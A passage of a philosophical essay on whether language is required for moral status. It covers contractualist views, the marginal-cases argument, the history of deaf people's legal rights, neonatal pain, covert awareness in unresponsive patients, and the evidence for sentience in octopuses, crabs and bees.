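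Rawls applied the veil of ignorance to justice, and Carruthers extends it to all of morality. The people behind the veil don't know who they are, but they know they are rational agents and not animals. They therefore have no self-interested reason to protect animals, so animals get no direct moral standing. On this view, direct moral standing depends on rational agency, and language is one way to show it. Carruthers agrees that if chimpanzees had mastered English, gone to university and made human friends, it would be absurd to deny them moral standing.

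An animal can still get some protection indirectly, as it did on Kant's view. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Carruthers as saying that torturing a cat for fun is wrong because it shows an indifference to suffering that may extend to other people. If someone could take a pill that reliably kept his cruelty to cats from affecting how he treated people, this reason would disappear, but most of us would still think he should leave the cat alone.

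Infants are a problem for contractualists because, like animals, they can't agree to a contract. In an essay reproduced in Animals Voice's *Animal Nations*, Regan objects that under contractualism, young children are protected only because their parents and others care about them. We would have duties that involve children, but "no duties to them". Animals that people are fond of would be protected in the same way, but a rat would get no protection.

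Carruthers avoids part of this objection. He argues that rational contractors would give direct rights to every human being, because excluding some humans could lead to more and more people losing protection, endanger social stability, and weaken our natural sympathy for human suffering. He doesn't think excluding animals carries these dangers. So a baby has a right of its own in his system, but the reasons for granting it concern the safety of rational adults and depend on how people happen to behave. If a society could draw a firm line at, say, the age of two and never exclude anyone else, most of his argument for giving rights to babies below that age would fail.

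Howells-Whitaker and Lazar list the philosopher Mark Rowlands among several writers who try to extend Rawls's account to animals. Rowlands argues that nobody earns the capacity to reason any more than they earn rich parents, so the contractors behind Rawls's veil of ignorance should not know whether they will be rational agents either. They would then want protection in case they turned out to be hens. Carruthers could reply that a contract with hens is pointless because hens can't keep it, but the contractors would be choosing rules for those who can keep them, and those rules could cover how to treat those who can't.

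T. M. Scanlon's contractualism doesn't depend on self-interest. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), he holds that an act is wrong if others could reasonably reject every principle that would allow it. The test is whether we could justify the act to everyone it affects. In a 1982 essay, Scanlon had set two conditions for being owed such a justification, and a being could meet both without understanding the justification itself. It must have a good of its own that is comparable to ours, and there must be something it is like to be that being. He thought that anything able to feel pain seemed to qualify.

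By 1998 T. M. Scanlon was more cautious about including animals. He centred the morality of what we owe to each other on beings that can judge reasons, and argued that infants and severely disabled people belong because they are born to human parents. He left open whether animals belong too. Even if they don't, he thought, hurting them needlessly is wrong in a broader sense, because we have reason to prevent their pain.

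### When the rules come from a conversation

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas makes language more central than contractualists do. According to his discourse ethics, a moral norm is valid only if everyone it affects could accept it as a participant in a discussion free of force and deception. He bases this on what speakers commit themselves to when they argue. Someone who claims that a rule is right commits herself to defending it with reasons, so she can't consistently exclude people whose objections she would rather not hear.

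This is an attractive account of how people who can argue should settle their disputes. Its strong case against silencing anyone doesn't justify ignoring beings that can't speak. A pig is affected by rules about pig farming but could never take part in discussing them. If "everyone affected" includes the pig, no such rule can be valid. If it includes only possible speakers, the account's defenders have to explain why the effects on the pig don't matter.

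In later remarks on discourse ethics, Habermas wrote that we have duties to animals that resemble moral duties, because we interact with animals and treat them as partners, though not as equal ones. This is plausible for a dog or a horse, but it provides much less protection for an animal that nobody meets, and he did not think it could support duties to plants or whole species.

A common proposal is to let trustees speak for those who can't, as courts do when they appoint a guardian for a child. Scanlon discussed the idea without committing himself to it. The trustee asks which rules the being would have reason to reject and argues against them on its behalf. A pig's trustee would presumably reject a rule allowing farmers to keep it in a stall too narrow to turn around in.

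Trustees can represent beings that cannot take part in moral discussion, but someone still has to decide which beings get one. Since 2017 New Zealand law has treated the Whanganui River as a legal person, with two people to speak for it. It is unclear whether the river has a good of its own, which they could get wrong, or whether they really speak for the people who love it. Language can't determine who gets a trustee, because no being that needs one for this purpose can speak for itself. The likeliest test is whether the being's life can go well or badly for it, which is very close to Bentham's question of whether a being can suffer. If we accept that test, the being's claim exists before anyone discusses it, and the discussion decides how much weight to give it.

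A trustee also has to know what is good for the being. That is fairly easy to judge for a pig in a narrow stall and much harder for a creature unlike us. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar raise a similar worry about artificial persons. They write that our grasp of what such a being could reasonably reject "seems precariously thin".

### If some humans can't speak either

The table sorts these positions by where they leave animals without language and what they imply for humans who lack it too.

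| View | Animals without language | Humans without language |
|---|---|---|
| Frey | Excluded from having interests, though their pain is real | Infants have no interests either |
| Leahy | Excluded from harms that need awareness of one's fate | The same reasoning would apply |
| Francis and Norman | Ranked lower | Most share in family relations and communication |
| Carruthers | Protected indirectly | Have direct rights, granted for the sake of social stability |
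| Habermas | Excluded from agreement, but owed duties if we interact with them | Others would have to represent them |
| Singer | Equal consideration for equal interests | The same |
| Regan | Equal right to respect for those with a life that matters to them | The same |

The last column is the basis of the species-overlap argument, which philosophers have often called the argument from marginal cases. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a general version. Applied to language, it runs:

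1. If lacking language justifies denying direct moral status to an animal, it justifies denying it to a human who lacks language.
2. It does not justify denying it to that human.
3. So it does not justify denying it to the animal.

The argument is valid, but it shows only that a lack of language isn't a good reason to deny an animal moral status. Some animals might still lack moral status for another reason.

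One answer is that a being counts morally if it is human. Speechless humans are no counterexample to this view, but it abandons the language criterion, since a human without language now counts and a talking ape might not. Carruthers raises another problem by imagining that the partners in infertile couples turn out to belong to two different species that look and behave alike. It would be outrageous for the larger species to deny rights to the smaller.

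Some philosophers appeal to potential, since a baby will normally learn to talk. Rawls says that moral personality requires only a capacity, whether or not it has been realised, which brings in most children. Francis and Norman say instead that a child is already growing into human relationships and responding to the adults who teach it. Both versions cover healthy infants, but not a baby who will die of an illness before saying a word or an adult whose brain injury is permanent, yet almost nobody thinks that we may hurt them freely.

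Francis and Norman also complain that Singer groups very different people together. They point out that people with Down's syndrome typically have language and can form plans, so these people don't belong in the argument. The correction is fair, but it only reduces the number of cases. At the other extreme are infants with anencephaly, who are born without most of the brain. Francis and Norman accept that these infants may have a weaker claim on us, and note that opinion is divided. If such an infant feels nothing, it has no interest in avoiding pain, so Singer can agree with them. The hardest case for Francis and Norman is a human who feels pain but will never be able to speak.

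Frey eventually accepted the unwelcome conclusion, writing in the 1980s that if the benefits of research justify experiments on animals, he could find no reason that always ruled out experiments on humans with a comparable quality of life. Very few have agreed with him, and many take his conclusion as a reason to reject one of his premises.

Carruthers gives a better answer by challenging Singer's whole way of arguing. He thinks a feature's relevance always depends on a point of view. Who wins a tennis match matters to someone who has bet on it, but not to someone who simply enjoys good tennis. To an impartial, sympathetic observer, intelligence and species are irrelevant to how much a pain matters, but to a contractualist they are relevant, so Singer's argument has no force against a convinced contractualist. Carruthers makes a related complaint about Regan, who holds in the preface to *The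 Case for Animal Rights* (reproduced by the National Humanities Center, 2011) that human and nonhuman "subjects-of-a-life" share a basic right to respectful treatment. These are beings with beliefs, desires, memory and a welfare of their own. Carruthers objects that Regan relies on considered moral beliefs and never says what the moral point of view is.

He is right that the overlap argument can't persuade someone who accepts everything contractualism implies. But most people judge a moral theory partly by what it implies about babies, and Carruthers plainly cares about passing that test, since he argues that contractors would protect them. The second premise rests on a conviction about infants that is at least as secure as any theory that bases morality on agreement. People who share that conviction should think that hurting an infant is wrong mainly because of what it does to the infant.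 They then need to explain why the same pain in a pig is not also a reason against hurting the pig.

### Is feeling the only thing that counts?

Bentham's question can also be too narrow. Several recent philosophers deny that sentience is the only ground of moral status, and some base status on abilities that seem closer to language.

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar think that a being without feelings could be a person, and they connect personhood with justification. They take from Rawls the idea that a person needs two "moral powers": a sense of justice, which is the ability to understand fair terms of cooperation and act on them, and a conception of the good, which is the ability to form, revise and pursue a view of what makes one's life worthwhile.

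They imagine an AI system that has both powers but no feelings, until an upgrade makes it as sentient as a shrimp. If personhood required sentience, the system would go at once from counting no more than a chair to being a full citizen, which seems too large a change for so small a gain in feeling. This is a good objection to adding sentience as a last requirement for personhood. It has less force against Singer, who could say that the upgraded system has an interest in avoiding pain and that this interest counts according to its strength. They also describe a person who feels pleasure and pain only faintly. Nobody would call her less than an equal citizen, so equality can't rest on feeling alone.

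Their definition of a person doesn't mention communication. They say observers can attribute the moral powers based on behaviour, so a being that kept fair terms and pursued its own plans without communicating could in principle qualify. But they ground the powers in mutual justification, in which each party offers reasons the other could accept. They also suggest that an AI system could have a conception of the good by composing and amending a description of its values. It's difficult to imagine a being offering reasons without something that works like language, so in practice most beings that met their definition would be able to communicate.

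This would make language important for full political membership but not for moral status in general. Following Rawls, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar hold that animals have interests that give them legitimate claims on us, and that we owe them compassion and humanity but not justification. They acknowledge that Rawls postponed the question of people with severe intellectual disabilities, and that critics such as Eva Kittay and Martha Nussbaum found this unsatisfactory. On this view, a being without language has a real but lesser claim, much as it does for Francis and Norman.

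Other challenges concern what kind of inner life matters, if any. David Chalmers thinks that consciousness can be enough for moral status, even without pleasure or pain. Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenic Kirk-Giannini argue that something could have a welfare without being conscious. If they are right, sentience is sufficient for moral status but not necessary, and there are more moral patients than Bentham thought. Neither view gives a reason to exclude an animal that suffers.

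Carruthers, in later work, and the philosophers François Kammerer and Neil Levy go further and doubt that conscious experience has any special moral importance. Anyone who accepts this needs another explanation of why an injured animal's condition is bad, and a natural one is that the animal wants it to stop. Frey's claim that wanting requires language would then matter much more, because an animal without wants would have no other basis for moral concern. But his argument depends on treating every belief as a belief about a sentence, and an animal struggling to pull its leg out of a trap doesn't seem to need a sentence to want to be free.

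## What happened when the criterion was applied to humans who could not speak?

We can check the language criterion against deaf people, newborn babies and unresponsive hospital patients in a way we can't with octopuses. Some deaf people and some patients later gained or regained language and described what it had been like to be without it, and almost nobody now doubts that a newborn can be in pain. If the criterion misses minds in these humans, it may well miss them in beings we can't check.

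### Deaf people before the courts

In 531 the emperor Justinian ruled that a person born both deaf and unable to speak could not make a will, leave a gift that took effect at death, or free a slave. Anyone who lost hearing and speech through a later illness kept these rights if they could write the document in their own hand. A deaf person who could speak faced no restriction. Justinian based these distinctions on whether someone could put their wishes into words, and he assumed that people born deaf and mute never could. *On the Legal Rights and Responsibilities of the Deaf and Dumb*, a nineteenth-century treatise, criticises Roman law for assuming, out of ignorance, that such people could not be educated.

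These rules did not deny that deaf people had minds. A will has to be clear after its maker is dead, so requiring writing makes some sense whatever anyone thinks of the maker's intelligence. Romans also seem to have been more flexible in other matters. *The Legal Status of the Deaf* follows an earlier writer, Guyot, in holding that for practically the whole of the Empire, Romans let deaf people with enough intelligence perform many legal acts that needed neither speech nor writing.

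According to Legal History Miscellany's *Hearing and Speaking the Law in Medieval England* (2020), an accused person in a medieval English court had to plead for himself aloud, because "only words from his mouth were authentic". Courts later asked juries to decide whether a silent defendant was "mute of malice", meaning he would not speak, or "mute by visitation of God", meaning he could not. In the seventeenth century the judge Matthew Hale wrote that the law presumed a person born deaf and mute to be an idiot. But he made an exception for those who showed understanding, which he said many did by signs.

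Hale's rule is close to Descartes's view, which also counted signs as language. But the rule puts the burden of proof on the deaf person, and it works only if somebody in the courtroom can understand the signs.

### Kant's doubts about signs

Immanuel Kant was harsher than Hale. *Kant on Language and the (Self-)Development of Reason* (Lu-Adler, 2023) quotes notes from his logic lectures that record Kant's view that "without words one cannot think at all". He also tied words to hearing. *Kant, Soemmerring and the Importance of the Sense of Hearing* (Capozzi, 2014) collects his remarks, including one from 1782 that people born deaf never reach concepts like those of people who can hear.

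Samuel Heinicke ran a school in Saxony where he taught deaf pupils to speak, partly by having them feel their throats. Kant knew of this work and doubted that it could give the pupils general concepts. In his *Anthropology* (1798) he wrote that someone taught in this way turns sounds into a feeling of his own speech muscles and "never arrives at real concepts", because the signs he needs "are not capable of universality".

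The concept *dog* covers every dog, and Kant seems to have thought that a feeling in the throat was too particular to stand for all of them. But the sound of the word "dog" is particular too. It stands for every dog because speakers use it that way, and people can use a felt movement or a handshape the same way.

Kant held a version of the constitutive claim, that there can be no thought without language, and combined it with a narrow idea of what language is. Together they exclude more people than either would alone. Descartes would have accepted a fluent signer as a thinker, but for Kant fluency in the wrong kind of sign was not enough. Lu-Adler shows that he reasoned similarly about hearing people. He classed the languages of "Orientals" as symbolic, made of images where European languages have words. He concluded that their speakers, who talked, wrote and argued with one another every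 day, could not judge from concepts or have a pure morality.

### Languages that children made up

For a long time most teachers shared Kant's low opinion of signing. In 1880 an international congress of educators in Milan declared speech better than signing for teaching deaf children, and many schools in Europe and America then banned signs. Linguists began to take sign languages seriously in 1960, when William Stokoe showed that the signs of American Sign Language are built from a small set of handshapes, locations and movements that mean nothing alone, much as spoken words are built from sounds. They later found that sign languages have grammars as rich as those of spoken languages. Signers discuss the past, what might happen, and all the general ideas that Kant thought they could not grasp.

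Descartes remarked that people born deaf usually invent signs. Deaf children who have nobody to learn from are a better test of this than signers who may have learned their language from others, as hearing people do. In 1977 Susan Goldin-Meadow and Heidi Feldman described six deaf children, aged from about one and a half to four, whose hearing parents were trying to teach them to speak and did not sign. The children invented gestures for things and actions and combined them in consistent orders. In 1998 Goldin-Meadow and Carolyn Mylander reported that the gesture systems invented by deaf children in the United States and Taiwan were more like each other than like the gestures of the children's mothers. So the children were supplying much of the structure themselves.

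Starting in the late 1970s, new schools in Nicaragua brought deaf children together. The children pooled their home signs, and over the following years younger pupils turned the mixture into a full language.

All this supports Descartes on a point that he had based only on casual observation. Deaf children usually develop language if they have somebody to sign to. The people whom Kant dismissed, and many whom the courts presumed to be idiots, would have passed Descartes's test if anyone had learned their signs. They were wrongly excluded by a cruder test that counted only speech or writing.

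It is harder to establish whether people thought before they had a developed language, because the only witnesses are the people themselves, remembering it later. William James reported in 1890 that Melville Ballard, a deaf teacher, recalled wondering as a boy how the world began, some years before he learned to write, when he had only home signs. Wittgenstein asked how Ballard could be sure that he had correctly translated his wordless thought into words. Helen Keller, who lost her sight and hearing at nineteen months, wrote that before her teacher came she had not known that she existed. Yet her autobiography describes her locking her mother in the pantry during those years and enjoying it, which suggests that she had more of a mind then than she later remembered.

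Better evidence comes from people who still have very little language. Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas (2009) studied deaf adults in Nicaragua who had learned an early, simple form of the new sign language. These adults had few signs for thinking or knowing and did badly on a false-belief test that used hardly any language. Those whose language grew over the next two years also improved on the test. This favours Davidson's premise that a full concept of belief depends on language, but it counts heavily against his other premise, that nobody can have beliefs without that concept. These adults had friends and daily routines, and it would be absurd to say that they believed nothing until they learned a sign for believing.

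In 2011, Elizabet Spaepen and colleagues found a similar gap with numbers. Nicaraguan adults who used only home signs and had no counting words could not reliably match sets of more than three objects. They lived in a society that uses money and numbers, so lack of exposure is an unlikely explanation. Language seems to make some thoughts possible, but people who lack those thoughts still have many others.

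### Surgery on newborns

A newborn can't pass any version of the test, spoken or signed, and into the 1980s surgeons operated on many newborns with little or no pain relief. A common method, the Liverpool technique, combined a muscle relaxant, which paralyses the patient but does not relieve pain, with nitrous oxide, which is too weak to serve as an anaesthetic for major surgery. *Pediatric Perioperative Stress Responses and Anesthesia* cites a report from that decade in which 77% of babies having an operation to tie off a blood vessel near the heart received a muscle relaxant either alone or with nitrous oxide.

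A paralysed baby cannot cry, grimace or pull away, so the drug removed most of the evidence of pain that a newborn can give a surgeon.

Doctors operated in this way for two reasons. Some doubted that newborns feel pain. According to *Effectiveness of Non-Pharmacological Methods, Such as Breastfeeding, to Mitigate Pain*, they thought a baby's reactions were muscle reflexes, and *Frontiers in Pain Research* connects the doubt to the baby's immature nervous system. Others feared the drugs, because anaesthetics might damage a tiny heart and opioids such as morphine can stop a patient breathing. *Fetal Pain* treats this second reason as the more important, noting that many clinicians cited the risks of opiates "rather than evidence of insensitivity". A survey of British paediatric anaesthetists published in 1988 supports this view, since most of them thought newborns feel pain but few regularly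 gave them opioids after surgery.

The difference matters morally because a doctor who thinks a baby is in agony, but withholds the drug for fear it will kill, faces a terrible choice between two harms and has every reason to look for a safer dose. One who thinks the baby feels nothing has no reason to look. Many doctors probably feared the drugs and also had some doubt that babies felt pain, and the doubt would have made it easier to withhold the drugs.

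When doctors explained a baby's cry as a reflex, they were giving the explanation Descartes gave for a machine that cries out when touched. An adult can answer that explanation by saying that it hurts, and in practice that report settled the question. Babies could make no such report and there was nothing to take its place, though nobody argued simply that babies feel no pain because they can't talk.

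### The fentanyl trial

In 1987 Kanwaljeet Anand, Wolfgang Sippell and Albert Aynsley-Green reported in *The Lancet* a randomised trial of 16 premature babies having the operation near the heart described above. All received nitrous oxide and a muscle relaxant, and eight also received fentanyl, a strong opioid, at 10 micrograms per kilogram of body weight.

The babies without fentanyl had much larger surges of stress hormones such as adrenaline and noradrenaline. *Pediatric Perioperative Stress Responses and Anesthesia* reports that the levels stayed raised for up to 24 hours after surgery. These babies also had more circulatory and metabolic problems afterwards and needed more ventilator support. Anand and colleagues also studied 36 newborns, 27 of them born at term, having operations other than heart surgery. Peak hormone levels were lower in the babies who received halothane, an anaesthetic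 gas, along with the nitrous oxide.

The 1987 trial directly tested whether opioids were as dangerous to babies as doctors feared. They had withheld the drugs partly because opioids might stop a baby breathing, but the babies who received one needed less ventilator support. With only sixteen patients, the trial couldn't rule out rare disasters. It tested less directly whether babies feel pain, though many accounts treat it as proof that they do. A surge of adrenaline is a bodily response, and someone who called a baby's cry a reflex could call the surge a reflex too. Still, once giving the drug looked safer than withholding it, even a small chance that newborns feel pain was reason enough to use it.

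Andersen (2020), in *To know where we came from*, credits research and Jill Lawson equally for the change in practice. Lawson told the public about her premature son Jeffrey, who had open-heart surgery without anaesthesia and later died. In September 1987 the American Academy of Pediatrics advised doctors to give newborns anaesthesia for surgery.

Another old argument was that newborns can't remember pain. It was weak, since a patient who forgets an operation may still have suffered during it. The claim about memory was also at least partly false. In 1997 Anna Taddio and colleagues followed baby boys to their vaccinations at four or six months. Boys circumcised without pain relief reacted most strongly to the needle, and uncircumcised boys reacted least. Boys circumcised with an anaesthetic cream fell in between. The boys presumably had no conscious memory of the circumcision, but it had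 changed how they responded to pain.

By then psychologists had also found ways to measure a newborn's pain without words. *Personal perspectives* describes a system from the 1980s that scores specific movements of a baby's face. The 1979 definition of pain by the International Association for the Study of Pain mentioned how people describe it, and critics complained that this left out babies. The 2020 revision adds a note that being unable to communicate does not rule out pain in a human or an animal.

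### Patients who seemed to be unconscious

An adult who shows no visible response after a brain injury seems much more likely to have no mind than a newborn does. In 1994 an American medical task force concluded that patients in a persistent vegetative state are "unaware and insensate". Hawkins (2026) contrasts this statement with more recent evidence in *Can she hear me?*.

The best-known challenge came in 2006, when Adrian Owen and colleagues scanned a 23-year-old woman who had been in a vegetative state for five months. They asked her to imagine playing tennis and then walking through her home. *Recovery of consciousness after acute brain injury* reports that each instruction increased blood flow in the regions that healthy volunteers use for the same task. Owen's team answered the objection that the word "tennis" might have triggered this activity automatically. They argued that an automatic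 reaction would have faded sooner, whereas the activity lasted the full thirty seconds until they told her to rest.

In 2010 Martin Monti, Owen and others reported on 54 patients with disorders of consciousness, five of whom could change their brain activity on request. One of the five, a man, answered yes-or-no questions by imagining tennis. When doctors re-examined the five at the bedside, they found some sign of awareness in three, so careful observation would have detected awareness in those three without the scanner.

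Jan Claassen and colleagues (2019) looked at patients much sooner, a median of four days after injury, using EEG in intensive care. They asked 104 unresponsive patients to keep opening and closing a hand, then to stop. In 16 of them (15%), the recording distinguished the two commands although the hand did not move. What happened to the patients afterwards gives a partial check on the test:

| | Brain response to commands | No brain response |
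|---|---|---|
| Patients | 16 | 88 |
| Followed commands before leaving hospital | 8 (50%) | 23 (26%) |
| Could manage alone for eight hours a day after a year | 7 of 16 (44%) | 12 of 84 (14%) |

Patients with a hidden response were about three times as likely to reach this level of independence, 44% against 14%. Hawkins writes that they were over four times more likely, but that figure comes from the study's odds ratio of 4.6, which compares odds rather than probabilities. The difference supports the idea that the EEG detected something real, though a patient's recovery doesn't prove that she was aware in the first week. Of the 19 patients who did well after a year, 12 had shown no response on the EEG. They may have regained consciousness later, or been conscious during the test and failed it.

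The 2024 study by Bodien and colleagues, which found a hidden response in about a quarter of such patients, mostly examined them at a later stage, a median of 7.9 months after injury. Trauma had caused half of the injuries. Hidden responses were more common in younger patients, in those with traumatic injuries and in those injured longer ago. The count also depended on how many tests patients had. Only about a third of the participants had both a scan and an EEG, but 36 of the 60 patients with a hidden response came from that group. A second test makes researchers more likely to detect a hidden mind, but also more likely to mistake noise for one.

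More recent work has looked for responses too small for a doctor to see. In 2025 a team at Stony Brook University filmed the faces of comatose patients while giving them commands such as "open your eyes". Software that tracked movements of the skin detected eye-opening about four days before clinicians did.

### Failing a test of hidden awareness

Patients who recover can sometimes say whether a test failed to detect their awareness. Hawkins describes a scanner study in which three patients showed no sign of following commands. One of them later recovered enough to communicate and reported that she had understood the task and tried to do it, so her result was a false negative. One report isn't enough to estimate how often this happens, and most patients never recover enough to give one.

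All of these tests require the patient to understand a spoken instruction. *Uncovering Consciousness in Unresponsive ICU Patients* separates patients who follow commands on such tests from those whose brains process speech without evidence that they are conscious of it. Neither group includes a conscious patient who can no longer understand speech.

In 2015 Caroline Schnakers and colleagues gave the standard bedside examination for consciousness to 24 stroke patients with aphasia. Eleven had the most severe form, which affects both speaking and understanding, and three of those eleven scored as only minimally conscious, although they had no recorded period of coma. The examiners knew that these patients were awake because they knew about the stroke. If the same three had arrived after a car crash, unable to move, a scanner test using spoken commands would very probably also have failed to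 detect that they were conscious.

A newborn would also fail Owen's test, and so would a healthy adult who heard the instructions in a language she didn't know. The technology replaces the patient's answer with a brain signal. This greatly helps people who understand English but can't move, but it can't detect a mind that has no language, so we can't use its results to estimate how many such minds there are. The quarter of patients identified in the 2024 study includes only those who still understood what the researchers asked.

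This is why several clinicians and ethicists want doctors to presume that unresponsive patients are conscious, whatever a scan finds. Hawkins takes this view. She cites the philosopher Matthew Braddock, who argues that wrongly denying personhood to a conscious patient is worse than wrongly granting it to an unconscious one. She recommends that doctors strongly consider pain relief for all these patients, including those who fail the tests.

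The presumption has drawbacks. Pain-relieving and sedating drugs can make a patient less alert, which may slow recovery and make signs of awareness harder to spot, so Hawkins asks doctors to review the decision over time. Families can also be distressed to hear that someone they thought was beyond suffering may not be. These are reasons to choose doses and words carefully, as they are with patients who can speak, but they don't justify the older practice of treating a patient's silence as permission to leave pain untreated.

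## What evidence of feeling can replace words?

Newborns cannot say whether they are in pain, so psychologists learned to score their facial movements. Nobody can do that with a crab, whose face is part of a rigid shell. The UK government commissioned a team led by the philosopher Jonathan Birch at the London School of Economics (LSE) to find out whether crabs, octopuses and their relatives can feel. The team reviewed more than 300 scientific studies. In *Review of the Evidence of Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs and Decapod Crustaceans*, Birch, Burn and colleagues (2021) grant that the best evidence of feeling in other people is their ability to report it, and that scientists lack this evidence even for other mammals.

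For mammals, scientists rely on anatomy. The neocortex, a sheet of tissue with six layers, is the part of the human brain most closely linked to experience, and other mammals have one too. Birds have a structure with similar connections, though its cells form clusters rather than layers. Fish have nothing that closely resembles the neocortex, and some scientists still doubt that fish feel. Octopuses and crabs, whose ancestors split from ours more than 500 million years ago, lack even our basic division of the brain into forebrain, midbrain and hindbrain. But a different structure can serve the same function, as octopuses can see with eyes that differ greatly from ours. Birch's team therefore looked for evidence partly in how octopuses and crabs behave.

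### Eight criteria and a way of counting them

Two criteria on an influential 1991 list were whether an animal has opioid receptors and whether it responds to painful things much as a human would. Birch and colleagues found the first too narrow, since an invertebrate might dampen pain with other chemicals, and the second too easy to satisfy. People who touch a hot stove start to pull their hand away before they feel pain, so an animal that pulls away may be showing only a reflex.

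The table gives the team's own eight criteria in simplified form, with its confidence that three groups of animals meet them.

| Criterion | Octopuses | True crabs | Nautiluses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Nociceptors, sensory cells that respond to damaging stimuli | Very high | High | High |
| 2. Brain regions that combine information from several senses | Very high | Very high | Low |
| 3. Nerve pathways from the nociceptors to those regions | High | Low | Low |
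| 4. Painkillers, or the body's own chemicals, change the response to harm | High | Very high | Low |
| 5. Weighing harm against reward | Medium | Low | Low |
| 6. Flexible protection of the injured spot | Very high | Very high | Low |
| 7. Learning to connect harm with something else | Very high | High | Medium |
| 8. Seeking out painkillers when injured | High | Very low | Very low |

"Very high" confidence leaves no room for reasonable doubt, and "high" confidence means the team was convinced but some room for doubt remained. "Low" confidence means there is little evidence either way, not that the animal probably fails the criterion. The team counted the criteria that an animal meets with high or very high confidence. Meeting seven or eight counts as very strong evidence of sentience, five or six as strong evidence, three or four as substantial evidence, and two as some evidence. If an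 animal meets one or none, sentience is unknown or unlikely.

Octopuses meet seven of the criteria, true crabs five, squid and cuttlefish four, and nautiluses, which hardly anyone has studied, one. Schnell et al. updated the work on cephalopods (all of these animals except the crabs) and reached the same counts. The team never had high confidence that an animal failed a criterion, so a low count mostly reflects a lack of research.

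Birch and colleagues check their criteria by pointing out that laboratory rats would meet all eight and jellyfish would not convincingly meet any. This is reassuring, but only because it matches what most scientists already believed about these animals. The team chose not to give the criteria numerical weights, because any weights would be partly arbitrary. But counting the criteria weights them equally, even though the team considers the eighth far stronger evidence than the first. For this reason, the team calls the scheme a rule of thumb.

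Counting the criteria also means treating each one as separate evidence. Suppose an animal has a 10% chance of being sentient before anyone studies it, and each criterion is twice as likely to hold for a sentient animal as for a non-sentient one (both figures are invented). Meeting three independent criteria would raise the chance to about 47%. If the three always occurred together, meeting them would raise it only to about 18%. Nicola Clayton, who wrote the review's foreword, wondered whether the fourth and eighth criteria are linked in this way, since both concern painkillers.

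### From the review to the statute book

Birch and colleagues recommended that animal welfare law treat all cephalopods and decapods (crabs, lobsters, crayfish and shrimps) as sentient, including species nobody has tested. British law already protected every vertebrate, although much of the evidence about mammals comes from laboratory rats, and the team saw no reason to require more evidence for invertebrates. On 19 November 2021 the government agreed to extend a bill before Parliament to both groups, according to LSE's *Octopuses, crabs and lobsters to be recognised as sentient beings* (2021).

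The minister responsible, Lord Goldsmith, said that "the science is now clear that crustaceans and molluscs can feel pain". But the team had written that nobody could settle the question beyond reasonable doubt, and it had not examined snails, mussels or any other molluscs except cephalopods.

The UK Parliament's *Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022* sets up an Animal Sentience Committee, which can report on whether the government has paid "all due regard" to how a policy might harm animals. Ministers must respond in Parliament within three months. The Act does not make it an offence to boil a lobster alive. Birch's team had also asked for the Animal Welfare Act 2006 to cover cephalopods and decapods, but the new Act does not make that change.

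Jowitt (2022), in *Some Thoughts on the Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022*, calls the Act's name misleading because the Act covers only listed animals, not all sentient ones. Ministers can add other invertebrates if both Houses of Parliament approve. As passed, the Act covers the nautilus, which meets one criterion for sentience, but not the bumblebee, which has since done well in experiments.

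### Experiments on harm and reward

Crook's octopus experiment bears on the eighth criterion. She let each pygmy octopus explore a tank with a spotted chamber at one end and a striped one at the other, and noted which it preferred. The next day she sedated it, injected dilute acetic acid or salt water into one arm, waited for it to recover and shut it in its preferred chamber for 20 minutes. Five or six hours later she let it choose again. The eight octopuses given acid now avoided that chamber, while the seven given salt water showed no change in preference.

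In a second experiment, Crook gave octopuses lidocaine, a local anaesthetic, and shut them in the chamber they had originally liked less. Octopuses with acid in the arm came to prefer that chamber. Those without acid did not, so lidocaine itself was apparently not pleasant.

A reflex is an immediate response to a stimulus, but the octopuses avoided a pattern on a wall hours after an injection they had received elsewhere and under sedation. The final test involved no needle and no fresh acid. This sort of learning also needs the central brain. *Designing Brains for Pain* describes experiments that used mild electric shocks to train octopuses to reject a particular object. Octopuses whose upper brain had been removed kept accepting the object despite the shocks.

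The lidocaine result is less secure than the avoidance result. Sinmez and colleagues report that Schnell and others criticized Crook for having no group that received acid and then salt water instead of lidocaine. The octopuses may have preferred the lidocaine chamber only because they had been in pain in the other one. Without the eighth criterion, octopuses would meet six criteria instead of seven, and the evidence would drop from very strong to strong.

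Place preferences can be hard to interpret even in animals whose pain few people doubt. Sinmez and colleagues describe calves that had their horn buds removed under local anaesthetic. The calves preferred a pen where they had also received the painkiller meloxicam, but they spent less time in a pen where they had received another painkiller, ketoprofen. The experimenters suggested that the pain grew as the ketoprofen wore off during the session, but they did not test this.

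Robert Elwood and colleagues studied how hermit crabs weigh harm against reward, which is the fifth criterion. Hermit crabs live in empty snail shells and prefer some kinds to others. Elwood's team gave crabs small electric shocks inside their shells. Brown and Birch (2025) report in *When and why are motivational trade-offs evidence of sentience?* that stronger shocks made more crabs leave. But it took a stronger shock to drive a crab out of a shell it liked, or out of any shell when the water smelled of a predator. A simple reflex would make crabs leave at the same voltage, whatever the shell. For 24 hours after the shocks, the crabs were also more ready to investigate and choose other shells.

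*Motivational trade-offs and modulation of nociception in bumblebees* (Gibbons, Versace and colleagues, 2022) reports similar behaviour in bumblebees. Bees chose between two kinds of feeder, marked by colour. One kind always held a 40% sugar solution and was sometimes heated to 55°C. The other stayed cool and held a solution of between 10% and 40%. When the two were equally sweet, the bees overwhelmingly chose the cool one over the heated one. As the cool feeder's sugar became weaker, more bees chose the heated one. They had to choose by colour before they could taste the sugar or feel the heat, so they were relying on memory rather than recoiling from a hot surface.

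Jenny Read and Vivek Nityananda (2026) challenged the statistics. They argued that the result matters only if the effect of heat depends on how much sugar the other feeder offers, because otherwise a bee could be adding a fixed dislike of heat to a fixed liking for sugar. With a simpler model and all 41 bees, they found no significant dependence. They also objected that the original team had excluded bees and that the result depended on a single bee.

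In *Reassessment confirms motivational trade-offs and modulation of nociception in bumble bees* (2026), Gibbons, Versace and colleagues replied that their critics had tested the wrong model. The original analysis had excluded nine bees that failed to prefer the sweeter feeder even when neither was hot. Its P value was 0.033, meaning that chance alone would produce an effect at least this strong about 3% of the time. The value was 0.037 with all 41 bees included and 0.041 without the disputed bee. The finding holds in all three analyses, but each value is just below the usual cut-off of 0.05, so another laboratory ought to repeat the experiment. In a separate test of only ten bees, they kept the same preferences when the feeders held only water and none was hot.

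### Can an animal weigh harm without feeling it?

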